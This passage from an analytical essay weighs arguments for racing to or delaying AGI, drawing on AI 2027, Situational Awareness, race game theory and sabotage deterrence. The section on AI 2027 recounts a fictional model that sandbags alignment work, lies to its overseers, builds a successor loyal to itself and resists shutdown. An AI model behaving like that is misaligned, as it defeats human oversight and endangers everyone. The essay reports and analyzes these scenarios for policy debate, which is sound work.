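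| Advanced AI | Very large | Large | Hard to train secretly, easy to copy | Open |

Human cloning, the clearest case of restraint, resembles AI least. Nuclear power is closer to AI in profitability and visibility, but it has substitutes and AGI would not. Nuclear weapons are the best match for military value, and both sides can cite them as evidence. Governments failed to prevent an arms race, yet after 80 years only nine countries have the bomb, and Grace counts non-proliferation as an impressive feat of coordination. Encryption is a good guide to what happens once someone has copied a finished model. But training a new model still takes many chips in buildings that inspectors can find, which gives governments a chance to control it that they never had with encryption.

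None of the technologies that people have restrained was both as profitable and as militarily valuable as AI, so those cases are weak evidence that people could give up AGI forever. They are stronger evidence that people could delay it, and the two essays are close on this point. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, while Grace concedes that people probably won't avoid AGI forever and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years.

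Grace thinks a couple of years could be worth a lot. Each one gives 8 billion people another year to do something useful about the problem. Politics can also change quickly, as opinions about Covid-19 did in February 2020, so one year of delay might lead to several more. She suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit adds that humanity can get better at coordinating its actions, a possibility the Mechanize essay leaves out.

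### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Companies rarely defend their work with a theory of history. They more often use a narrower claim, the replaceability argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. If our company stays out, another will build AGI at about the same time.
2. Staying out would therefore change who builds AGI, with little effect on when.
3. The company that took our place would be less careful.
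4. Our joining in doesn't make the other companies faster or more reckless.
5. We should therefore build AGI ourselves.

Barnett and colleagues want full automation soon, so their argument doesn't depend on a less careful rival. But replaceability limits the good they can do as well as the harm. If AGI will arrive on the same date without Mechanize, the company can't save anyone by hurrying. Yet their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago compares them to Calvin, who believed in predestination but preached constantly to win converts. The founders can avoid the contradiction by saying that AGI is certain and only its date can change, but then an engineer who turns them down also changes the date.

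The replacement may also come later, or be worse at the job. Drago mentions that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to add half a billion more before he accepted. No company would pay that much for someone it could easily replace. Individual researchers may matter less as AI agents take over more of the research, but AI companies still compete fiercely for them.

A new company can also speed up its rivals, because its products show them what is possible and attract investors to the whole field. Drago argues that the current AI boom owes much to a few choices that nobody had to make. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI released ChatGPT even though most people there didn't expect it to succeed.

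Another weakness of the claim about less careful rivals is that every developer can make it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic's founders left it to start a company they thought would be more careful. Someone at Anthropic could leave for the same reason. Four companies might each believe the other three are less careful, but at most one can be right, and all four speed up the field.

Grace also questions whether a determined rival is a good reason to build. In her simplest arms race, two players have ten units of wealth each. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player should build, regardless of what the other does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if either or both players build. If the other player builds, a player now loses 6 units on average by building and 10 by holding back, so she should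 still build. If the other player holds back, she loses 1 unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. Each player should now do whatever the other does, which makes a promise of mutual restraint worth having.

With these payoffs, players should always build if the risk is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Grace made up the numbers, which make losing to a rival as bad as extinction. If the winner takes only one unit from the loser instead of ten, building is never worthwhile when there is any risk of destruction. A company that would be nearly as happy with its rival's AGI as with its own has almost no reason to race, even if it is sure the rival will go ahead.

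### Anthropic and the "Race to the Top"

Anthropic is the most prominent company to have justified its existence by the difference it would make. Amodei writes that its founders expected the world to face less danger from AI with Anthropic than without it. They thought a developer could change the odds of disaster, for example by training a model carefully or holding it back when something looks wrong. The founders of Mechanize hold nearly the opposite view. Besiroglu told Patel that he expects economic forces acting on many organizations to matter more than the preferences of any one lab. Both companies build AI, but if the Mechanize founders are right that a lab's choices matter little, Anthropic's main reason for existing is a mistake.

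Amodei expects Anthropic to change how its competitors behave, as well as to take a worse company's place. He calls this influence on competitors a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to compete for employees. When someone joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar effects with customers and the press.

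If this works, Anthropic would make AI safer even if a rival built AGI first, which avoids the usual problem with replaceability. The evidence is Amodei's own account of thousands of recruitments, and he has a stake in the conclusion. Even if a rival takes an interest in a practice, the risk of catastrophe may not fall.

Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead when its mission required it, and that the company has surely made many mistakes. He also denies that "Race to the Top" means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, and he now wants the whole field to slow down.

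In one of Grace's models, you can lower the risk of doom without racing. Suppose an unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and a rival is putting all its effort into speed. You can race too and have a 50% chance of winning, or put all your effort into safety and certainly lose. Half of your safety work will carry over to the rival. Grace finds that you should choose safety, even if you expect the rival to make somewhat worse use of a successful AGI. If the risk falls in proportion to safety work, this choice cuts it from 7% to 3.5%.

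The result assumes that the rival will use the research and that you can do the research without building advanced models yourself. Anthropic's supporters could fairly dispute both assumptions. Grace is skeptical that having well-meaning people in charge helps much if nobody knows how to align the system they switch on, though she says she would still "pay a lot to be in the room".

### How much safer a developer has to make AI

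The delay test can show how much good a careful company must do to make up for the speed it adds. Suppose its work brings AGI three months sooner. If AGI would prevent all ordinary deaths, having it three months sooner would save 15.5 million people, but it would also leave three months less for safety work. If a full year of delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, three months would lower it by a quarter of a point, saving 20 million lives in expectation. The speedup therefore causes an expected net loss of 4.5 million lives. To make up for that, the company must otherwise lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.06 of a percentage point.

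The table gives the break-even amount for other estimates of what delay achieves. The last column is for someone who takes the impersonal view, under which a few months of ordinary deaths hardly matter compared with the risk of extinction.

| Fall in risk from a year's delay | Break-even, counting people now alive | Break-even, impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| None | Could even raise the risk by 0.19 points | Zero |
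| 0.5 points | Could even raise the risk by 0.07 points | 0.125 points |
| 1 point | 0.06 points | 0.25 points |
| 2 points | 0.31 points | 0.5 points |
| 4 points | 0.81 points | 1 point |

Erdil's doubts about delay put him near the top row, where a company does good just by moving fast. Yudkowsky is harder to place because he expects little from a single year of research but also wouldn't expect a careful company to lower the risk by much.

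Suppose the company has a one-in-four chance of building AGI first, and its system would carry a 9% risk of catastrophe while its rivals' would carry 10%. The company's safer system then lowers the overall risk by 0.25 percentage points. If a year's delay is worth one percentage point, this reduction is four times what is needed on the person-affecting view and only just enough on the impersonal one. If the company also succeeded in starting a Race to the Top, and its example led every rival to cut its risk from 10% to 9.9%, the overall risk would fall by another 0.075 percentage points.

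The result looks worse if several companies enter and all overrate themselves. Suppose four companies enter, each brings AGI forward by three months, and none is safer than the company it displaced. AGI then arrives a year sooner with no reduction in risk. At one percentage point of risk per year, this loses 80 million lives and saves 62 million, although each company calculated that it was doing good.

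The months may not be equally valuable either. If safety work achieves more late than early, as in Bostrom's "swift to harbor" plan, a company could speed up the field at first and still reduce the overall risk by persuading everyone to wait later. For example, if a year of safety work lowers the risk by half a percentage point early on and by two points later, losing three early months and gaining three late ones lowers the risk by 0.375 of a point, or 30 million lives, without changing the final date. The company can achieve this only if its rivals stop as well.

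## "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027": similar dates, different advice

People who advise the US government usually see China as the most important rival. Two widely read forecasts by former OpenAI employees center on that rivalry and give nearly the same date. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that the United States must reach superintelligence first. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes humans at everything in 2027. Most of the *AI 2027* team now want governments to delay superintelligence until 2040.

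### Two routes to 2027

Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows about threefold a year, and that better algorithms provide another threefold gain. Together they multiply to about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold between 2023 and 2027. He adds "unhobbling", meaning changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to work by itself. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, models had gone from roughly a preschooler's ability to a smart high-school student's, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027.

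Kokotajlo and colleagues relied more on a measure from the evaluation group METR, which rates AI by how long a skilled person would need to do the coding tasks it can handle. That time doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doubling kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would manage tasks that take people years. That month in the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain gets a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding job its best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

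Both forecasts then have AI taking over AI research. Aschenbrenner thought that hundreds of millions of AGIs could do ten years of work on algorithms in a year or less. In "AI 2027", OpenBrain reaches that tenfold speedup in June 2027. By September it has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because computing power limits how many experiments they can run. Superintelligence arrives in December. "AI 2027" considers it plausible that this whole stretch would go five times faster or slower. At the slow end, the nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence become almost four years.

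| | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone in 2027 | AGI | Superhuman coder in March, superintelligence in December |
| Confidence in the date | "Strikingly plausible" | The most likely year, with later medians |
| Security of model weights | So weak that China could steal AGI | China steals a leading model in February 2027 |
| US lead over China | Comfortable, if labs protect their secrets | Two months by August 2027 |
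| Alignment | Unsolved but solvable | Unsolved, and OpenBrain's best model turns against it |

The dates match less well than they seem to. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By the time they published, 2027 was only the single most likely year. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. A forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still expect AGI later without contradiction, because the later years combined are more probable. *Situational Awareness* calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which is vaguer still and could mean anything from perhaps 20% to 70%.

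The two forecasts also differ about China. Aschenbrenner thought China could outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and Chinese-made AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. In *AI 2027*, China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Even with a stolen model, it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, and the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

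Kokotajlo and colleagues think the United States is more likely to win, which should, if anything, make them keener to race than Aschenbrenner is. They must therefore oppose racing for another reason.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and killed 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that never disobey, and might never lose power. He therefore considers losing the race to China a catastrophe even if the AI does exactly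 what its owners want.

But he thinks the winner also needs a large lead. He expects the worst safety problems in the middle of the jump to superintelligence, when the leading developer may need to stop for, say, six months or move much of its computing power to alignment research. It can do so only if nobody is close behind. He calls such a pause or shift "cashing in" part of the lead, and says that having a two-year lead rather than a two-month one "could easily make all the difference".

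The delay test shows what he means. If the United States is two years ahead and stops for six months, it is still 18 months ahead. The only harm from the delay is then about 31 million deaths from ordinary causes, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.39 percentage points. If the United States is only two months ahead, the same delay leaves it four months behind. China launches first, and what American researchers learned during the delay helps only if China uses it.

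Aschenbrenner advises moving fast now and possibly delaying later. Most urgently, he wants labs to protect their algorithms and weights from foreign governments, because theft of a model would quickly erase the lead. He expects a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because "no startup can handle superintelligence". Once ahead, the United States would offer the peaceful benefits of AI to countries that accepted its safety rules, much as it did with nuclear technology.

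Under this plan, a lead is valuable because a few months might be enough to disarm an enemy, but that is also a very good reason never to give up a few months. Aschenbrenner could reply that giving up six months of a two-year lead would still leave a decisive lead of 18 months. That is true, but the president would have to be confident that the lead really was two years and that no spy had just cut it to two months.

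### One vote, two endings

*AI 2027* is partly a story about people who have a lead and must decide whether to slow down and risk losing it. In September 2027, OpenBrain's staff find inconclusive signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to its workings, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes that read its internal activity pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to an older model, while other researchers and executives point out that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. After someone leaks the evidence to the press, the decision goes to a committee of company leaders and government officials.

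In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. China, three months behind and frightened by its own evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal, and in 2030 they wipe out humanity with biological weapons.

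The vote in the slowdown ending goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the private link between copies of Agent-4, questions them separately, catches them telling contradictory lies and shuts the model down. It brings in enough outside experts to quintuple its alignment expertise. The replacement they build has to reason in readable English and speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. As DeepCent catches up in November, the president merges the five trailing American projects into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain still loses its lead by December, but it has five times DeepCent's computing power and gradually regains it. In January 2028 it has an aligned model about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Superintelligence arrives in April, only four months later than in the race ending, and humans stay in control.

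In the slowdown ending, a government-backed American project spends its lead on alignment, gets back in front and signs a treaty afterward, which is very close to what Aschenbrenner recommended. But *AI 2027* warns that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation". It does favor the vote to slow down. However, the ending describes what it considers most likely to keep humans in control from the same bad starting point, and it doesn't endorse many of the decisions involved.

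In one ending of "AI 2027", some alignment researchers beg for more time before OpenBrain hands its work to a superintelligence, but they don't get it because DeepCent is too close behind. Everyone survives because the new model is aligned, but 10 to 20 executives and officials, a few of whom have daydreamed about taking over the world, are left in charge of the most powerful technology in history.

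AI Futures Project, the organization behind "AI 2027", later published the scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which treats it as plausible that a model as capable and misaligned as Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight". If so, a slowdown would have to start before anyone builds Agent-4.

### Plan A

The recommendations came in July 2026 with a new scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe it as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI does AI research and each advance speeds up the next. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of alignment work. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also force labs to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries.

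Plan A is a form of pacing that still allows drastic change, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. In the delay test, a 13-year halt would lose about as many lives as removing a 10% risk would save. Plan A also delays superintelligence by 13 years, from 2027 to 2040, but AI would keep advancing in the meantime. If that slower AI prevented half of the ordinary deaths in those years, lowering the risk by five percentage points would be enough to make up for the rest.

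AI Futures Project followed this with more immediate proposals. In August it published tentative ideas for pacing American companies through domestic regulation, and in September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the ideal was an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

One of their reasons is Chinese espionage. They think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. Aschenbrenner made nearly the same prediction and concluded that the labs need better security. Both responses make sense, and a government could adopt both. But if securing the labs will take years and the model is only months away, only the pause keeps China from getting the model.

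### Where the advice divides

Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Aschenbrenner calls it a solvable problem that could easily go wrong in a rush, and *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives his view as "probably doable". A two-year lead over China is enough if alignment needs six extra months, but no plausible lead is enough if it needs ten years. In that case, anyone who wants to solve alignment first has to find a way to slow China down too.

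In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", the fix takes about three months, but that ending describes how its authors thought things could go well. The fix also depends on reading the model's thoughts in English. OpenAI's chief scientist has reported that advanced models can already manipulate their written reasoning, which makes a three-month fix harder to believe. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were saying flatly that companies were not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers.

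Someone could agree with Aschenbrenner about alignment and still doubt that the leader would stop. In *AI 2027*, humanity survives if two committee members change their minds. The people who want to continue aren't especially foolish, since their evidence is ambiguous, their rival is close and they have a compromise that sounds responsible. A longer lead would make stopping easier, but in the race ending OpenBrain's lead grows from two months to three and the company takes this as a reason to carry on. Scenarios aren't evidence about what real governments would do, but neither is Aschenbrenner's assumption that the United States would use its lead well, and his plan depends on that assumption holding when the temptation to delay stopping is strongest.

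Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty is "fanciful". He argues that any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling behind by months could mean falling behind forever, so each side would expect the other to cheat. He adds that countries have struggled to keep climate agreements, which ought to be much easier.

*AI 2027* is almost as pessimistic about a late deal. By December 2027 both countries have been developing ways to check on each other, but neither fully trusts these methods or wants to look weak, and the talks produce nothing. Even the treaty of July 2028 is really the work of two superintelligences, one of which is secretly betraying China.

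Plan A recommends a deal in 2026, while "AI 2027" predicts that a deal in 2027 would fail. The two positions are consistent because cheating gains a country much more once AI does the research. At Agent-4's speed, a country that broke the rules for a week would gain a year of algorithmic progress, so an inspector who needed a month to find a hidden data center would be far too late. Before research is automated, a month of cheating gains only about a month of progress. Aschenbrenner's objection is strongest, as he says, for the period "around superintelligence", and Plan A tries to secure a deal before then.

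That still leaves the problem of checking what China does. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, note that even some groups that favor a slowdown consider it unworkable for now, because the United States couldn't be sure that China had slowed down too. Choussat and Khoja disagree, and in their title they blame politicians. If they are right, Aschenbrenner's best reason for racing is much weaker. He would still fear dictatorship, but a treaty that holds both countries back also protects against that, at least while it lasts.

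### Criticisms and the record so far

Critics of *Situational Awareness* first questioned its date for AGI. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that its case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted how much of it was speculation and projection. This criticism was fair in 2024, since any trend can change, but it is weaker now that Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

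Aschenbrenner also has money at stake. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay. Anyone who believed his forecast would want to invest, so the fund is little evidence of whether it is right. But the fund is a reason to scrutinize his advice, since it would presumably benefit from an American building boom and not from a treaty to limit AI.

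The most common confusion about *AI 2027* came from its title, which many people read as a prediction that AGI would arrive that year. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were later. A deeper problem is that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Lifland accepts this, but thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is improbable. Specific hypotheses are also easier for other people to check than a vague warning.

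*Checking in on AI-2027* found the world about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, though it looked at the predictions that were easiest to verify. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before allowing for AI's help with research, they expected somewhat slower progress than that, because computing power and research staff would not keep growing as fast.

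Meanwhile their forecasts moved away from 2027 and then back. The table includes figures from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When | Whose forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated researcher | End of 2028 |
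| November 2026 | Whole group | Automated researcher | 2027 |

The milestones get harder going down the table, so the forecasts have moved closer by more than the dates suggest. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter in August.

The big change in November came mainly from one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. In their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by then had been less than 4%. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3-fold, in which case AI alone would be speeding up progress about 1.2-fold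 and the world would look much less like *AI 2027*.

The AI 2027 group's advice became more urgent because Kokotajlo's median date for the automated researcher moved from the end of 2028 to 2027. The group wanted a deal to delay superintelligence before the move and still wanted one afterward, preceded by a pause. Aschenbrenner's later work doesn't include a comparable update on China or lab security, although he and Trammell argue in a 2025 paper that fast growth can lower the total risk of catastrophe.

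An early AGI may be worse for Aschenbrenner's plan in "Situational Awareness" than for the one in "AI 2027." He wanted the United States to have secure labs and a healthy lead before AI began to automate research. If the "AI 2027" forecast is right, the country has about a year left to secure the labs and can use only the lead it already has.

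## The race between the United States and China: models and evidence

Suppose Tom and Vera both believe that China is three months behind the United States. Tom concludes that the United States shouldn't pause, because China would take the lead before the pause ended. Vera concludes that the United States shouldn't race, because a country with a three-month lead has too little time to make its AI safe, and a country trying to catch up has even less. To choose between these arguments, they need to know how each country would react to the other, and how bad it would be to lose the race compared with losing control of the AI.

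### Why rivals cut corners

In a race dynamic, each competitor spends less effort on safety because it fears falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen even when every team understands the danger.

In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0, when teams don't mind who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

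If two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, and a win avoids disaster with probability s. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, disaster becomes one point more likely. Each team therefore gains by cutting safety until s falls to 50%, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. If both had chosen total safety, each would still have won half the time, and their average payoff would have been twice as high.

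For n teams, the formula is s = µ/(e × n), capped at 1. A high µ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than recklessness. The table shows the percentage chance of disaster in races with µ = 1, calculated from this formula and the paper's formulas for better-informed teams.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
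|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. In a five-team race, a team that cuts safety by a point still gains a point in its chance of winning. But it would otherwise have won only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose from making its own AI riskier. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

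More surprisingly, knowing a rival's progress can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose e is 1 and both teams know that one of them is 0.2 ahead. The team behind can win by setting its safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. It gets nothing if the leader wins, so it will do this whenever it can. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. The average gap between two random teams is a third, so the average risk is two-thirds.

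With a lead of 0.8, the leader could maintain 80% safety. Aschenbrenner is right, at least in this model, that a long lead allows caution. But less enmity also helps. If e falls to 0.5, a leader only 0.2 ahead can double its safety level from 20% to 40%.

The model is limited because no team can stay out of the race and each sets its safety level only once. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, object that it doesn't cover the incentives behind countries' decisions to invest. The model's finding about information suggests that hostile rivals should keep their progress secret, but as Armstrong and colleagues note, secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

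### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider countries that can choose not to race. They argue that a race is self-defeating if we grant two assumptions behind proposals such as Aschenbrenner's government AI project. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

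If both assumptions hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. China might not attack if it hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States could try to hide the project, but the enormous data centers it needs would be hard to conceal. China might also hold off because it thought it could win, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Chinese theft of the technology would erase the American lead, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

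The conditions that would give one country a decisive advantage also make losing control of AI more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, so only a sudden leap in capability would put one country decisively ahead. Sudden leaps give researchers the least time to develop methods of control. Even if the United States won and kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower American institutions as easily as they could defeat a foreign army, and so end the democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

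Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. But the 10 is an invented number, and if mutual restraint were worth only 3, the country would need to see more than a 50% chance.

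They also give an example in which a country should race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about national survival should go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%. It should hold back only if an agreement would bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

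The assumption that governments are well informed is also doubtful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but also makes governments careless about losing control of AI. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If Fearon is right, both the danger of war and the benefit of winning the race are smaller. Someone could still want the United States to stay ahead for economic reasons, and Katzke and Futerman don't object to that.

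### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains. Grace's imaginary arms race changed from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when she added a 50% chance of destroying everything. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, works out how high the risk has to be for the race to superintelligence to become an assurance game too.

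Suppose each country values winning with a safe AI at +10, losing to the other's safe AI at −10 and a catastrophe at −90. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If neither races, nothing changes and both get 0. The table shows the average payoff for the United States when the first superintelligence carries either a 5% or a 20% risk of catastrophe. China's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

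| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 0 at either risk | −14 at 5% risk; −26 at 20% |
| **United States races** | +5 at 5% risk; −10 at 20% | −4.5 at 5% risk; −18 at 20% |

At a 5% risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether China restrains (5 against 0) or races (−4.5 against −14). China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get −4.5, though each would get 0 if both restrained. At a 20% risk, the race is an assurance game. Racing is still better for the United States if China races, but if China restrains, the United States gets 0 by restraining and −10 by racing.

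The right policy depends on which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect evidence that China was complying with a treaty would not help, because the United States would still gain by cheating. Only penalties large enough to change the payoffs would work. In an assurance game, neither country wants to cheat on a partner that complies, so each needs evidence that the other is complying. At a 20% risk, the United States should hold back if it is more than 44% sure that China will, but at a 12% risk it has to be more than 81% sure.

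With these values, the game changes at a 10% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe were only as bad as losing the race, the game would change at 50%. So if two governments both forecast a 20% risk, one that rates a catastrophe at −90 would keep a treaty it trusted, while one that rates it at −10 would break the treaty.

If losing to China were four times as bad, at −40, the game would still change at a 10% risk, because neither country can lose to a rival that isn't racing. But at a 20% risk, the United States would need to be 67% sure of China's restraint instead of 44%. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory can therefore reasonably demand stricter inspections, but that dread alone is no reason to reject a treaty that both sides would keep.

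The value of winning matters more. A commenter on the essay pointed out that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If that raised the value of winning from +10 to +30, the game would change at a 25% risk, and a 20% risk would again produce a prisoner's dilemma.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries can change the payoffs without a treaty by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system in which rivals disable any country's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already in this position and should manage it deliberately.

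A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then covertly sabotage the work, for example by corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs badly. It would next move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then to missile strikes on data centers, and finally to threats against other targets. A project would be hard to protect, because an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it.

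In the payoff table, a threat like this can end a prisoner's dilemma. At a 5% risk, a country that races alone gets +5. If it would get −5 from a sabotaged project, a better-than-even chance of sabotage makes racing worse than restraint. The threat also works on a government that isn't worried about alignment, because China might sabotage an American project out of fear that the United States would lose control of its AI or out of fear that the United States would stay in control of it.

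Hendrycks and colleagues are very pessimistic about racing. They think that if people let AI automate its own development at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". Yet they reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could check compliance. They also reject an American Manhattan Project, because satellites could easily spot it and China would respond before it was finished.

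Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments agree on which actions would provoke which responses, keep large data centers away from cities, and allow inspections so that a rival doesn't attack an ordinary commercial service by mistake. The proposal for inspections weakens their objection to a moratorium, because inspectors who can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one well enough to prevent a mistaken attack can also help enforce a treaty. They could reply that a treaty still needs a threat behind it, which is a good argument for having both the treaty and the threat.

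Other researchers doubt that sabotage would work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that it could escalate into war, and expect it to slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. If companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and spies, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They add that a government might take the risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

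If AI research sped up as much as it does in "AI 2027", a government that spent a month debating whether to strike a rival's data centers would face a much stronger opponent by the end of it, and the strike could come too late. But a government that planned to strike at an earlier stage of AI development would have to threaten war over research that companies already do every day. A strike on a data center also would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

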